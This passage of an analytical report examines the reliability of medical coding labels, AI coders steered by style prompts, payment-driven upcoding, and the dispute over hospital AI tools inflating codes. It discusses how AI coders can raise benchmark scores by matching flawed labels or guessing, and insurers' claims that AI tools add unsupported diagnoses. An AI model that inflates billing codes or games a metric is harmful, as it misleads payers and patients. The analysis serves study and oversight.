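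The two sets had an average Jaccard similarity of 73%, which limits how well software that copied one set could score against the other. Shing and colleagues then asked two clinical coders to audit every code in both sets and give a written reason for each one they rejected. The auditors accepted 202 of the 225 ACI-Y codes (89.8%) and 197 of the 228 ACI-M codes (86.4%). Removing the rejected codes raised the similarity only to 77%.

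The audit made so little difference because, by a rough calculation, the auditors accepted about three-quarters of the codes that the teams disagreed about. If the averages held for all the notes pooled together, about 70 of the 453 codes would have appeared in only one set, and the auditors would have accepted about 50 of those.

Shing and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap is a matter of style. But the auditors judged only the codes each team had assigned, not the ones it had left out. In one ACI-Bench note, a man has shortness of breath and swollen legs. The doctor treats acute heart failure, orders a blood test for his type 1 diabetes, refers him to psychiatry for depression, and notes that his acid reflux is stable on medication.

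Suppose one coder records all four conditions and another records only heart failure. The second coder has made a mistake, because CDC guidelines require codes for the other conditions that affected the patient's care. The audit can't correct this mistake because it only removes wrong codes, and every code here is defensible. The Jaccard similarity therefore stays at 0.25.

The example Shing and colleagues use to illustrate style may have the same problem. The two teams gave one note completely different codes, and an auditor found all four defensible. For the main complaint, constipation, one team chose K59.09 ("other constipation") and the other chose K59.00 ("constipation, unspecified"). One team also recorded that the patient was unvaccinated against COVID-19, and the other recorded quadriplegia.

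The vaccination code is optional. The quadriplegia code is required if the condition affected the patient's care, which is plausible because paralysis often causes constipation. The two constipation codes are hard to defend together. CDC guidelines reserve "other" codes for details that have no specific code and "unspecified" codes for records with too little detail. The correct code depends on whether the note contained such a detail, although coders could disagree about whether a phrase was detailed enough.

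Another possible explanation is that one set of codes was better. Yuan and colleagues, who included Shing, had earlier described the ACI-M labels as "locally scoped and less consistent" and reported that outside clinical experts rated the team's own labels higher. The audit doesn't settle this, because the difference between the two acceptance rates is small enough to be due to chance.

A consistent style is also hard to establish from this comparison, because Das Baksi and colleagues relied on one expert coder, and Shing and colleagues don't report anyone coding the same notes again. A settled policy would therefore look the same as a one-off choice.

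The 23% gap that remained after the audit is best treated as a rough upper limit on how much of the difference came from permitted choices, because some of it probably came from omissions and ambiguous notes. The figure may not apply to hospital stays, because the notes studied had only about two codes each.

### Telling an AI coder which style to use

Developers usually ask an AI coder to predict codes from the note alone. Shing and colleagues write the task as:

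p(code | note, style)

The probability that a coder assigns a code depends on the note and the coder's style. The guidelines determine which codes are allowed, and style determines which of those the coder chooses. On this view, a code that doesn't match the reference labels may still be correct under another style.

The researchers wrote a rubric to describe style, based on their data and on conversations with professional coders. It has ten dimensions, each scored from 1 to 5. Six concern diagnosis codes, and four concern the CPT codes on physicians' bills.

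| Dimension | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem scope | Main complaint only | Every documented problem |
| Inference | Only diagnoses named in the note | Diagnoses inferred from tests, drugs or context |
| Administrative codes | No Z codes, such as vaccination status | Every Z code that applies |
| Specificity | Always an unspecified code | Most specific code the coder can infer |
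| Active management | Only conditions whose treatment changed | Any documented condition |
| Other conditions | Only those central to the visit | All those mentioned |
| Evidence for procedures (CPT) | Full administrative details required | Procedure inferred from context |
| Visit level (CPT) | Lowest defensible level | Highest level the note can support |
| Modifiers, which add detail to a CPT code | Only when required | Used freely |
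| Diagnoses linked to a procedure (CPT) | Single most relevant | All that are remotely related |

A language model reads a sample of notes with their reference codes and scores each dimension that applies. The average scores form the dataset's style profile. The researchers turn this profile into written instructions and put them before each new note. For example, a score of 3 for problem scope becomes an instruction to include the main complaint and any other problems the doctor addressed that day. The AI coder, Claude Opus 4.8, needs no extra training.

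Shing and colleagues tested this on five datasets. CONV has notes summarised from outpatient conversations, and EHR has ordinary outpatient notes from several hospitals. The other three are the two ACI-Bench sets and discharge summaries from MIMIC.

The AI coder ran under five conditions. In the "no style" condition, it received only a basic prompt. In the "matched" condition, it also received the dataset's average profile, which came from notes outside the test set. In the "oracle" condition, it received a separate profile for each note, based on that note's own reference codes. The last two conditions were deliberate mismatches, with every profile dimension set to 1 in one and 5 in the other.

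The table shows F1 for diagnosis codes, out of 100. The researchers calculated F1 for each record and then averaged the results.

| Condition | CONV | EHR | ACI-Y | ACI-M | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No style | 44.5 | 28.8 | 47.7 | 45.8 | 48.8 |
| Matched | 59.1 | 55.2 | 69.6 | 65.9 | 46.1 |
| Oracle | 62.8 | 58.0 | 70.7 | 70.9 | 47.9 |
| All 1s | 35.2 | 51.1 | 50.7 | 54.4 | 10.7 |
| All 5s | 31.0 | 14.4 | 27.5 | 25.3 | 38.4 |

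The matched profile raised F1 by 15 to 26 points on the four outpatient datasets. It also helped other methods. Across all five datasets, four ways of prompting the model averaged between 39 and 49 without a style profile and between 52 and 56 with one. For CPT codes, the matched profile raised F1 by 5.4 points on CONV but lowered it by 1.6 on EHR.

On MIMIC, the matched profile lowered F1 by 2.7 points, and even the oracle profile didn't help. Shing and colleagues suspect that the rubric doesn't suit hospital stays. They designed it around outpatient visits with an average of 2.3 codes, whereas the MIMIC stays averaged 14.5. The MIMIC profile was near the top of some scales, including 4.5 for problem scope, which left little room to show differences between hospital coders.

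The disagreement may also arise because MIMIC's coders used the full inpatient record, while the AI coder saw only the discharge summary. Style instructions can't give the AI coder a diagnosis that appears only in the rest of the record.

### Whether style explains the higher scores

The large drops with the all-5s profile show that the AI coder follows instructions, but not that human coders differ in the same ways. Almost any instruction to code far too much would lower F1, regardless of why human coders differ. A harder test would have been to give the AI coder the profile of another real dataset, such as using EHR's profile on the CONV notes.

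The ACI-Bench results are especially hard to explain by differences in style between the two teams, because the teams' average profiles differed by at most half a point on any of the six diagnosis dimensions. In a separate comparison on the shared notes, the matched profile brought F1 to 67.5 against both sets of codes. The instructions therefore brought the AI coder closer to habits that both teams shared, and shared habits don't explain why the teams disagreed.

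Shing and colleagues attribute the similar profiles to gaps in the rubric. They argue that style still operates at the level of individual notes, because the oracle profiles raised F1 by about 23 points on both sets. But the matched profiles produced most of that gain. In the shared-note comparison, the oracle profiles added only 3.2 points for ACI-Y and 1.0 for ACI-M.

The oracle profiles also come from the reference codes. If a note's reference codes include several minor conditions, its profile will score high for other conditions, which directs the AI coder to look for them. Shing and colleagues present the oracle result as an upper bound, and a real AI coder couldn't have this information before a human had coded the note.

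Some of the gain may come from telling the AI coder how many codes to give. Suppose the reference has two codes and the AI coder gives six, including both correct ones. Its F1 is (2 × 2) ÷ (2 + 6) = 0.50. If it drops three of the wrong codes, F1 rises to (2 × 2) ÷ (2 + 3) = 0.80, even though it hasn't found any new diagnoses.

The all-1s profile gives some idea of how much this matters. On EHR, it raised F1 by 22.3 points, most of the 26.4-point gain from the matched profile. On MIMIC, it cut F1 to 10.7. MIMIC averages 14.5 reference codes per case, so a coder who gave a single correct code would score only about 13. A low code count could therefore account for most of the drop.

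The number of codes is probably only part of the explanation. On the two ACI-Bench sets, the matched profile beat the all-1s profile by 11.5 and 18.9 points, but the all-1s profile may have lost only because it produced too few codes. To test this, researchers could tell the AI coder only the dataset's typical number of codes and compare the result with the matched profile's.

Better general instructions also produced much of the gain. Shing and colleagues' improved prompt, which had no style profile, raised F1 on ACI-Y from 47.7 to 60.9. Adding the matched profile raised it only another 4.8 points, to 65.7. The profile added 2.8 points to the improved prompt's score on CONV, but 17.6 on EHR.

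Some of these instructions may have corrected real errors by the AI coder. Yuan and colleagues found that language models often assigned too many codes, coded symptoms that a recorded diagnosis already explained, and coded suspected conditions in outpatient notes. The outpatient datasets had low average scores for inference, between 1.2 and 1.8, so their profiles included instructions to stay close to the diagnoses named in the note. Following those instructions should reduce rule-breaking as well as differences in style.

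Shing and colleagues also found that style scores for individual records tended to group by dataset, although the diagnosis scores overlapped considerably. They take this as evidence that style belongs to the data source, but the datasets also differ in their patients and kinds of notes. A clinic that mostly sees people with a single problem would get a low score for problem scope even if its coders were thorough. The two ACI-Bench sets share notes, so they don't have these differences, and their average profiles barely differed.

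The experiments show that written instructions can bring an AI coder much closer to a particular set of outpatient labels, but not how much of the disagreement between human coders comes from style.

### Styles that may break the rules

Shing and colleagues use "style" descriptively and don't endorse every style they measure. They say some preferences are within the guidelines, but others, such as coding a diagnosis that the doctor has documented only as probable, approach the limits of compliance.

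In four of the five datasets, that example breaks the rule against coding a probable diagnosis at an outpatient visit. Other parts of the rubric also go beyond what the rules allow. A coder who always chose unspecified codes would break the rule to code as specifically as the record supports. One who coded only the main complaint would miss other conditions that affected the patient's care.

The study's largest gain may therefore need a less favourable interpretation. The EHR labels averaged 1.4 for problem scope and 1.0 for other conditions, so they included almost nothing beyond the main complaint. Many of those visits may have dealt with only one problem. But if the coders left out conditions they should have recorded, the matched profile raised F1 by making the AI coder undercode in the same way.

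Before matching an AI coder to a hospital's style, developers should have an auditor check a sample of the hospital's records for missing codes as well as wrong ones. This is especially important where payment gives the hospital a reason to prefer that style.

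## How does payment change what gets coded?

A hospital earns more when its coders record certain secondary diagnoses, and a private insurer can earn more when its members' records make them look sicker. If money influences coding, reference labels taken from old bills will have the same bias. The influence is hard to measure because a bill lists the codes but doesn't show what was wrong with the patient. Researchers could reread the charts, but that is slow, and trained coders often disagree about which codes a chart supports.

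To measure how payment affects coding, economists look for cases where payment changed but the patients didn't. If Medicare raises the price of a DRG on 1 October, patients arriving on 2 October are about as ill as those who arrived on 30 September, so a jump in how often that DRG is coded probably reflects the price. Economists can also compare similar people under two payment systems, only one of which pays for diagnoses. Both methods estimate the total effect across a large group of patients but can't identify which individual codes are false.

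### How hospitals responded when Medicare changed its prices

Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, studied a change Medicare made in 1988. At the time, about 40% of DRGs came in pairs. For an irregular heartbeat, for example, the better-paid DRG was for patients who had complications or were at least 70, and the other was for younger patients without complications. Analysts found that patients without complications cost about the same to treat at any age, so Medicare dropped the age rule and recalculated the prices.

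Payment for the better-paid DRG in each pair rose by 11% on average and payment for the other fell by 6%, according to NBER's *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011), a summary of an earlier version of Dafny's paper. If the two DRGs in a pair had paid $5,000 and $4,000, these average changes would bring them to $5,550 and $3,760, raising the reward for recording a complication from $1,000 to $1,790.

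Medicare usually adjusts its prices to follow hospitals' costs, so if patients in a DRG become sicker, both the price and the number of recorded complications may rise without any upcoding. The 1988 price changes had a different cause, and their size varied from one pair of DRGs to another. In a 20% sample of Medicare stays from 1985 to 1991, the better-paid DRGs gained most in the pairs where the price gap had widened most, a pattern that sicker patients alone would not explain.

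The reform changed prices for 43% of Medicare admissions, and for-profit hospitals responded most strongly. NBER puts the extra payments at $330 million to $425 million a year. Dafny found little sign that patients in the affected DRGs stayed longer, had more surgery or spent more days in intensive care, as they probably would have if they had been sicker. Hospitals spent the extra money on care for all their patients, not just those in the affected DRGs.

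Dafny calls this response upcoding, but some of the added codes may have been true. Before 1988, a complication made no difference to the DRG of a patient over 70, so coders had little reason to look for one. After the reform, recording a complication raised the payment, by more in some DRGs than in others. A coder who searched hardest for real complications where they paid most would leave the same pattern in the data as one who made them up.

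### How private Medicare plans raise risk scores

Americans on Medicare can choose between the traditional programme, which pays for each service or stay, and a private plan under Medicare Advantage. Medicare pays a private plan a fixed amount for each member, adjusted by a risk score that predicts the member's costs from age, sex and recorded diagnoses. Medicare pays about 20% more for a member with a score of 1.2 than for one with a score of 1.0. This risk adjustment gives a plan a reason to record every diagnosis it can. In traditional Medicare, diagnoses don't affect what most physicians earn, so physicians have less reason to record them all.

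Different people choose traditional Medicare and private Medicare plans, so comparing the average scores of the two programmes would be misleading. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, instead used the average score of everyone on Medicare in a county. When people switch between programmes, the county still has the same people with the same illnesses, so its average would stay the same if both programmes coded alike. If the average rises as more people join private plans, the plans are probably coding more intensively.

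An invented county with 100 people on Medicare shows why this works. Under traditional coding, the 50 healthy people would each score 0.8 and the 50 sick people would each score 1.2. Only healthy people join private plans, and the plans' coding raises their scores by 10%, to 0.88.

| People in private plans | Average score in private plans | Average score in traditional Medicare | Average score in the county |
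|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 1.05 | 1.016 |
| 40 | 0.88 | 1.13 | 1.032 |

Private plans inflated every score, although they appear to have coded less if you compare only the two middle columns. The inflation is visible in the last column, where each person who switches adds 0.08 to the county's total.

The method assumes that people in the county don't become sicker for some other reason just as private plans grow. Geruso and Layton used the timing of score changes to check this. Medicare calculates each year's score from the previous year's diagnoses, so a plan's coding can't affect a new member's score until the year after they switch. Average county scores rose with that delay, which a sudden change in people's health wouldn't explain.

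Geruso and Layton estimate that people in private plans have risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have in traditional Medicare. The gap was larger where the insurer and the physicians belonged to the same organisation.

More recent estimates come from MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), the yearly review by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. By 2025, 55% of eligible people had chosen private plans. Coding intensity made private-plan members' risk scores about 14% higher in 2024 than those of similar people in traditional Medicare, and MedPAC projects a gap of about 10% for 2026.

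The law requires CMS to cut private plans' scores by at least 5.9% to allow for this. CMS may cut them further but never has. After the minimum cut, a score that was 10% too high is still about 3.5% too high (1.10 × (1 − 0.059) = 1.035), which MedPAC gives as about 4%. This excess will cost Medicare an estimated $22 billion in 2026.

Favourable selection, not coding, is the main reason private plans cost Medicare more. Plans tend to attract people who cost less than their risk scores predict. MedPAC estimates the total extra cost at $76 billion and attributes $57 billion of it to this selection. A person's risk score can therefore be too high for their costs even if nobody has added a code.

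The gap could fall from 14% to 10% without plans recording fewer diagnoses, because between 2024 and 2026 CMS phased in a new formula for turning diagnoses into scores, designed to reduce the effect of coding differences. MedPAC estimates that each year of the phase-in took 2.9 percentage points off the gap. Two more years of this after 2024 would have lowered it to about 8%, so the projection of 10% suggests that the underlying difference in coding was still growing.

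The choice of comparison also affects the estimate, because nobody can observe what score the same person would have had in the other programme. One common method predicts scores from facts that a plan can't change, such as age and sex, and attributes any remaining difference between the programmes to coding. This method underestimates the effect of coding if private members are healthier than other people of the same age and sex, and overestimates it if they are sicker.

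Coding intensity also varies widely among plans. In 2024, 16% of private members were in plans that coded less intensively than the 5.9% cut allows for, so the cut took too much from those plans. At the high end, eight insurers had scores more than 20% above those in traditional Medicare.

### True codes that still lead to overpayment

MedPAC uses the term coding intensity because the gap has several causes. Some plans submit fraudulent diagnoses, but plans may also document real conditions more completely than physicians in traditional Medicare do. The commission says it often can't separate these causes with the available data. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) is less careful and cites the commission's 2025 figure of $40 billion as the cost of "upcoding" by insurers.

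Medicare can overpay even if every extra diagnosis is true, because CMS calculates the value of each diagnosis from traditional Medicare's records, which are incomplete. Suppose 10 of every 100 people have an illness that costs $5,000 a year to treat, but physicians in traditional Medicare record it for only 6 of them. The 4 unrecorded cases raise the average cost of the 94 people without the code by about $213. A formula fitted to these records would pay $213 for everyone and another $4,787 for each person with the code, which adds up to the true cost of $50,000 for traditional Medicare's 100 people.

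A private plan with 100 identical members records all 10 cases. Under the same formula, it receives 100 × $213 + 10 × $4,787, or about $69,000, for the same $50,000 of care. Every code is correct by both the documentation and the clinical standard, yet the plan is overpaid by about $19,000. An estimate of overpayment therefore doesn't measure how many codes were wrong.

### Diagnoses added after the visit

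Legal cases can show how particular codes got into the record. The US Department of Justice accused affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, a large health insurer and medical group based in California, of pressing physicians to add diagnoses to patients' notes after their visits, sometimes months later, to raise risk scores. It alleged that the physicians hadn't considered many of these conditions at the visit. In January 2026 the affiliates agreed to pay $556 million to settle the case. The settlement didn't establish liability, and no court ruled on the diagnoses.

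The allegations expose a weakness in the documentation standard. If a physician adds a diagnosis to the notes months later, a coder who reads the finished record will find support for the code. The patient may even have the condition. The code would still be wrong because the condition played no part in the visit, but only someone who checked when the physician wrote each line could discover that. An AI coder trained on the final text alone would learn to treat the late additions like any other diagnosis.

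Other insurers have faced similar accusations. AHA points to a March 2026 settlement between the Department of Justice and Aetna, and a lawsuit Massachusetts filed against UnitedHealthcare in May. Hospitals have an interest in publicising these cases, because insurers are now accusing hospitals of using AI to inflate their own codes.

### The Blue Cross studies of hospital AI

Hospitals use AI at two stages that affect coding. AI scribes, also called ambient listening tools, turn conversations between physicians and patients into written notes. AI coders then search the notes, laboratory results and lists of past problems for conditions to bill, so they may rely on documentation that an AI scribe has written.

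Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, looked for the effects in hospital bills. They work for Blue Health Intelligence, a data company that serves the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers. Their March study covers stays from April 2022 to March 2025 by patients with private coverage from those insurers. It includes only DRGs with more than one severity level and counts a stay as complex if its DRG indicates a CC or MCC.

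The researchers compared the 10% of hospitals where complex stays grew fastest with all the others. They then looked at one code, D62, for anaemia caused by sudden blood loss, in women admitted to give birth, and grouped hospitals by whether their use of the code had grown by more than 30%. Severe anaemia after childbirth often requires a blood transfusion, which shows up in the bills, so they used transfusions to check whether patients were really sicker.

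| Share of stays | Hospitals | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex stays | Fastest-growing 10% | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| Complex stays | All others | 51.2% | 55.4% |
| Maternity stays with the anaemia code | More than 30% growth in the code | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Maternity stays with the anaemia code | All others | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Maternity stays with a transfusion | More than 30% growth in the code | 0.8% | 1.2% |
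| Maternity stays with a transfusion | All others | 1.1% | 1.1% |

At the high-growth hospitals, the anaemia code became three times as common, while transfusions rose by only 0.4 percentage points. Wennberg and colleagues conclude that the hospitals had changed how they coded and that their patients were not much sicker. This reading is the most plausible because the real rate of anaemia after childbirth is unlikely to triple at some hospitals in three years and barely change at others.

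The new codes may still have been correct. The high-growth hospitals started at about half the rate of the others, so they may have been undercoding. In 2022 they had one transfusion for every five anaemia codes, compared with about one for every seven elsewhere, as expected if they were coding only the more serious cases. By 2025 they had one for every ten. Some of these transfusions may have gone to women without the code, so the ratios are only rough.

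Catching up probably doesn't explain the whole increase. If the high-growth hospitals had ended with the same ratio of transfusions to anaemia codes as the others, their 1.2% transfusion rate would correspond to an anaemia code in about 9% of stays. They recorded one in 12.3%, so a little over half of the rise could be a correction. This assumes the other hospitals code at the right level, which nobody has checked.

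How the researchers formed the groups also exaggerates the contrast. They picked hospitals because use of the code had grown there, so the growth isn't a finding. A hospital that happened to record few cases at the start was more likely to qualify, and its count would probably have risen anyway.

### The audit of one hospital system

One Blue Cross insurer checked patients' charts in an audit of maternity cases at a hospital system with some of the fastest growth in complex coding in the country. The system had recorded the anaemia code in 2.9% of maternity stays in 2022 and 23.5% in 2024. The insurer and its own obstetrician found that fewer than 20% of the cases they reviewed met established clinical criteria for the diagnosis, as Wennberg and colleagues report.

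This is the study's best evidence of upcoding, because it compares the codes with patients' charts. Even if the share of valid cases were double what the audit found, more than half of the codes would still have failed. But the insurer saves money when its auditors reject a code, and the study doesn't report the number of charts or the criteria. The insurer also picked an extreme case, so we can't assume the result holds for the other high-growth hospitals.

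The audit judged the codes by the clinical standard. If a physician had written "acute blood loss anaemia" in the chart, the code still met the documentation standard, and the fault would lie with the diagnosis or with whoever or whatever prompted the physician to write it.

Even this hospital system may have undercoded in the past. If 20% of the 2024 codes were valid, real cases made up 4.7% of its maternity stays, more than the 2.9% it had recorded in 2022. The true share could be lower, since the audit found that less than 20% were valid. Still, the system may have begun to record real cases it had previously missed while adding many more false ones.

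### What the extra codes cost

Wennberg and colleagues estimate that the anaemia code alone added $22 million to the cost of maternity stays. For all stays, they calculated what patients treated in 2024–2025 would have cost if the share of complex cases had stayed at its 2022–2023 level, and attributed the difference from the actual cost to coding. Hospital costs per member rose by about 9% from 2023 to 2024, and by this method more intensive coding caused about a fifth of the rise.

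The calculation attributes every increase in complex cases to changes in coding, even if patients became sicker or hospitals began to treat simpler cases without admitting them.

In its announcement of the study, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) said that about $663 million for hospital stays and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care nationally "may be tied" to more aggressive coding with AI.

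In a second analysis, published in September, BCBSA estimated that its own member companies had $942 million in extra costs from 2023 to 2025. About 70% came from secondary diagnoses that moved stays into better-paid categories, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). One example was anaemia after major bowel surgery, which hospitals were recording more often without a matching rise in transfusions. The $942 million isn't an update of the March total, which covered the whole country.

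BCBSA says such diagnoses can come from a single laboratory value, which makes them easy for AI to find. The invented pneumonia patient's low sodium is an example. A tool that sent the physician a query about every abnormal result could add many codes without breaking the documentation rules.

### Whether AI caused the increase

Neither analysis shows that AI caused the increase. Wennberg and colleagues didn't know which hospitals used AI coders or when they started. They inferred a link because coding intensity rose as the tools spread. In an autumn 2024 survey they cite, 45% of 43 non-profit hospital groups were testing or fully using autonomous coding. They also list press releases about hospitals that bought AI tools, but they don't show that coding changed most at those hospitals.

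Coding intensity was rising before these tools arrived. The same study cites earlier research that found stays with major complications increased between 2012 and 2016 without a matching rise in disease severity. It also cites a government review that found a similar trend in Medicare from 2014 to 2019. A better test would compare the change in coding at hospitals that adopted an AI coder with the change over the same period at similar hospitals that hadn't yet adopted one.

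BCBSA's own staff are cautious about the cause. Luke Chalker, who runs its data science, told CNBC that several factors contribute to coding intensity and that AI is "playing a role" (reported by Bot Mutiny). Razia Hashmi, its vice president of clinical affairs, accepted that there might be "an element of correct coding" but thought technology-assisted upcoding more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*). BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee's *sharing insights on medical claims accuracy* goes further and says the insurer doesn't regard the mismatches it has found as fraudulent or intentional.

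Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS, also expects AI to "turbocharge" medical billing and raise costs in the short term, according to *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says* (Hughes, 2026). Axios reports that insurers and hospitals in a working group run by a Peterson institute agreed that coding intensity had risen, but they lacked good data for 2025, when AI scribes spread widely.

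### How hospitals and vendors respond

Hospitals object most directly to using transfusions to test whether an anaemia diagnosis is valid. Shawn Stack of the hospital finance association HFMA replies that physicians often manage anaemia after childbirth with iron, medication or monitoring, so "the absence of a transfusion does not invalidate the diagnosis" (HFMA, *Payer study*, 2026).

Stack is right that the coding rules accept other treatment, or just extra monitoring, as grounds for a secondary diagnosis. But his objection doesn't explain the change over time. Physicians could already treat mild anaemia with iron in 2022, so something must have led the high-growth hospitals to record it more often. To find out whether the new codes met the rules, the researchers would also have needed to look for iron prescriptions and repeat blood tests.

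Stack's explanation is better documentation. Hospitals have spent years training physicians to write fuller notes, and he says many AI tools find conditions already in the record that coders had missed or recorded inconsistently. The companies that sell the tools make a similar case in LaPointe (2026), *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. They say their products can correct years of under-documentation, and they blame the billing system for the higher costs.

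The AHA argues instead that hospital patients really are sicker, because the population is ageing, chronic disease is more common, and simpler cases increasingly go to outpatient clinics. It cites a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, which it describes as a standard measure of how sick patients are. But the index is the average DRG weight of a hospital's patients, and the weights depend on the codes. It would also rise if hospitals coded the same patients more intensively, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations. An ageing population also does little to explain why use of a code for anaemia after childbirth tripled at some hospitals.

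A study by Trilliant Health, a company that advises both insurers and hospitals, has an advantage over the Blue Cross work because it looked at six large hospitals and health systems that had publicly announced their use of AI scribes. It found that they billed for more high-intensity visits between 2018 and 2024. Trilliant suggests that physicians may previously have undercoded, partly because they feared breaking the law against false claims. It thinks fraud is unlikely because that would have required a conspiracy among unrelated health systems or with the software companies, HFMA reports.

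That argument is weaker than it seems, because hospitals that face the same prices and buy similar software could all drift towards higher codes without agreeing to cheat. The rules for choosing visit codes also changed during those years, which the AHA gives as another reason for the shift.

The chief executive of UnitedHealthcare expects the increase from AI to end in "saturation", according to Becker's *UnitedHealthcare CEO*. If hospitals are only correcting past omissions, they will eventually run out of real conditions to add. But growth would also stop once every hospital was upcoding as much as it dared, so a plateau wouldn't show whether hospitals had been correcting omissions or upcoding.

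### Upcoding, fuller documentation and corrected undercoding

Hospitals and insurers are arguing about three different changes that look the same on a bill. For the invented pneumonia patient, each would appear as a first bill without I50.31, the code for acute diastolic heart failure, and a later bill with it.

- **Corrected undercoding:** the physician had written "acute diastolic heart failure" all along, and the coder missed it the first time.
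- **Fuller documentation:** the physician had written only "heart failure", then answered a query by adding the type, which was clear from the ultrasound.
- **Upcoding:** the patient had swollen ankles and a dose of furosemide but no sign of heart failure, and the hospital recorded the code anyway.

The payment rises by the same $4,990 in all three cases. Claims data contain the code and the payment but not the physician's words, so researchers who have only claims can't tell the cases apart. They can test whether coding responds to money, as Dafny did, and measure how far one group's codes exceed another's, as Geruso and Layton did. Both results are compatible with any mixture of the three cases.

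Treatment data help somewhat in judging whether new codes are justified. If a diagnosis is coded much more often but nobody treats, tests or monitors patients for it, the new codes probably don't meet the rules. But the data have to cover every kind of care that would justify the code, so data on transfusions alone are not enough.

An auditor with the chart can identify corrected undercoding by checking whether the original notes already supported the code. To separate fuller documentation from upcoding, the auditor also needs test results and has to apply the clinical standard, because a physician can write down a diagnosis that the evidence doesn't support. Some cases will still fall between the two. Bot Mutiny reports that Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate but that some "clinically just don't really matter".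 For example, a mild anaemia that a nurse checked once could be real, documented and billable, but have made almost no difference to the patient's care.

Researchers could learn more from codes that don't raise payment. An AI coder that only corrects errors should add these about as readily as codes that do, and should sometimes remove a code that had raised payment. If the additions are mostly codes that move a stay to a higher-paying DRG, the hospital or its software is searching selectively, even if each added code is accurate.

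In October 2026, Medicare stopped counting the codes for homelessness as CCs, which makes such a test possible. If hospitals then record homelessness less often while treating as many homeless patients as before, payment will have led them to leave out accurate codes.

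## How reliable are the labels in public coding benchmarks?

Most research on AI coders uses MIMIC, whose reference labels are the codes that a Boston hospital put on its bills, so payment may have influenced them. When professional coders recoded 302 of the hospital's stays, they assigned fewer than half of the original codes. This doesn't prove that the labels are bad, because the hospital's coders had read documents that the later coders didn't have.

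### What MIMIC contains

Researchers use two versions of MIMIC, a dataset from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. MIMIC-III covers intensive-care patients from 2001 to 2012 and uses ICD-9, the code set that American hospitals used before ICD-10. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) introduced the newer version, which has ICD-9 codes for some stays and ICD-10 codes for others. MIMIC-IV includes 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients, according to Brown University's *MIMIC-IV* guide.

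Researchers use MIMIC mainly because it is large. *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows* (Gan, Rybinski and colleagues, 2025) mentions only a few other public collections, each with about 1,000 admissions. But MIMIC covers seriously ill patients at one hospital, and its ICD-10 records use fewer than a fifth of the available diagnosis and procedure codes.

The codes in both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from billing. The MIMIC-III page, MIMIC's *diagnoses icd*, states that the hospital produced them for billing at the end of the stay and that their order affects payment. The MIMIC-IV page, MIMIC's *diagnoses_icd*, adds that trained people chose the diagnoses after reading signed clinical notes. Neither page mentions a second coder or an audit.

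AI coders usually see much less than those trained people did. Gan and colleagues point out that most studies give the software only the discharge summary. This is still common. For example, *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) pairs each summary with both the diagnosis and the procedure codes for the stay. According to Cheng and colleagues, only a procedure or operative note is acceptable evidence for a procedure code, so a human coder couldn't assign procedure codes from the summary alone.

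The public release of MIMIC-IV includes discharge summaries and radiology reports but no progress, consultation or operative notes. MIMIC-III has more kinds of notes, but Yuan and colleagues object that they come from intensive care, while the codes cover the patient's whole time in hospital. They make the same complaint about MIMIC-IV, but it is out of date there because MIMIC-IV's notes come from the hospital-wide record.

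Many researchers also shorten the label lists by keeping only the 50 most common codes. In MIMIC-III, those codes account for 34% of all codes assigned, and Gan and colleagues found no stay whose codes were all among them. The shortened reference list for every stay therefore omits at least one code that was assigned.

### Correct codes that look unsupported

Suppose the invented pneumonia patient is diagnosed with acute kidney injury on her second day in hospital. A physician records the diagnosis in her progress notes and orders repeat blood tests. Her kidneys recover, and the discharge summary doesn't mention the problem. The hospital's coder reads the whole chart and adds N17.9, the code for unspecified acute kidney failure. This is correct under the rules because a physician diagnosed and monitored the condition.

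A researcher who has only the discharge summary will find no support for N17.9 and may conclude that the human coder made a mistake. An AI coder that reads the same summary will lose marks for leaving the code out. It could score better by guessing that similar patients often have kidney trouble, but a hospital wouldn't want it to guess.

*From Documents to Spans* (2026) gives this as the reason many MIMIC-IV codes have no evidence in the available text. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) estimate how many. They gave an annotator with a medical degree 150 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries and the codes for each stay, and asked for every passage that supported a code. The annotator marked supporting passages for 2,223 of the 2,422 codes, or 92%.

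Li and colleagues attribute the unsupported codes mostly to mistakes by the original coders, but their list of these codes suggests that the coders may have relied on notes missing from the dataset. The most common code by far, on about 20 records, is Z87.891, a history of nicotine dependence. Others record a do-not-resuscitate order, a patient's body mass index or the insertion of a central line. Hospital staff often record such things in nursing, dietetic or procedure notes, which MIMIC-IV doesn't include.

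Removing personal details may also have removed some of the evidence for the codes. PhysioNet, which distributes MIMIC, explains that software replaced anything it identified as personal information with three underscores. If it replaced a phrase about smoking by mistake, a correct code would lose its supporting evidence.

Some of the unsupported codes are more worrying. One record has I50.33, for acute on chronic diastolic heart failure, which counts as a major complication, like the invented patient's I50.31. Only someone with the full chart could find out whether the evidence is in a cardiologist's note or never existed.

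The 92% figure could be too high or too low. The annotator started from the code and could count indirect evidence, such as a drug the patient was taking, which may inflate the figure because a clinical coder isn't allowed to infer a diagnosis from a drug. But the annotator probably also overlooked some evidence, which would make the figure too low. A second annotator marked passages for some of the codes in 13 summaries, and on average the first had marked only 44% of the words the second chose. The set also can't be used to find codes that the hospital left out, because the annotators only looked for evidence for the codes they were given.

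### Diagnoses in the summary but not on the bill

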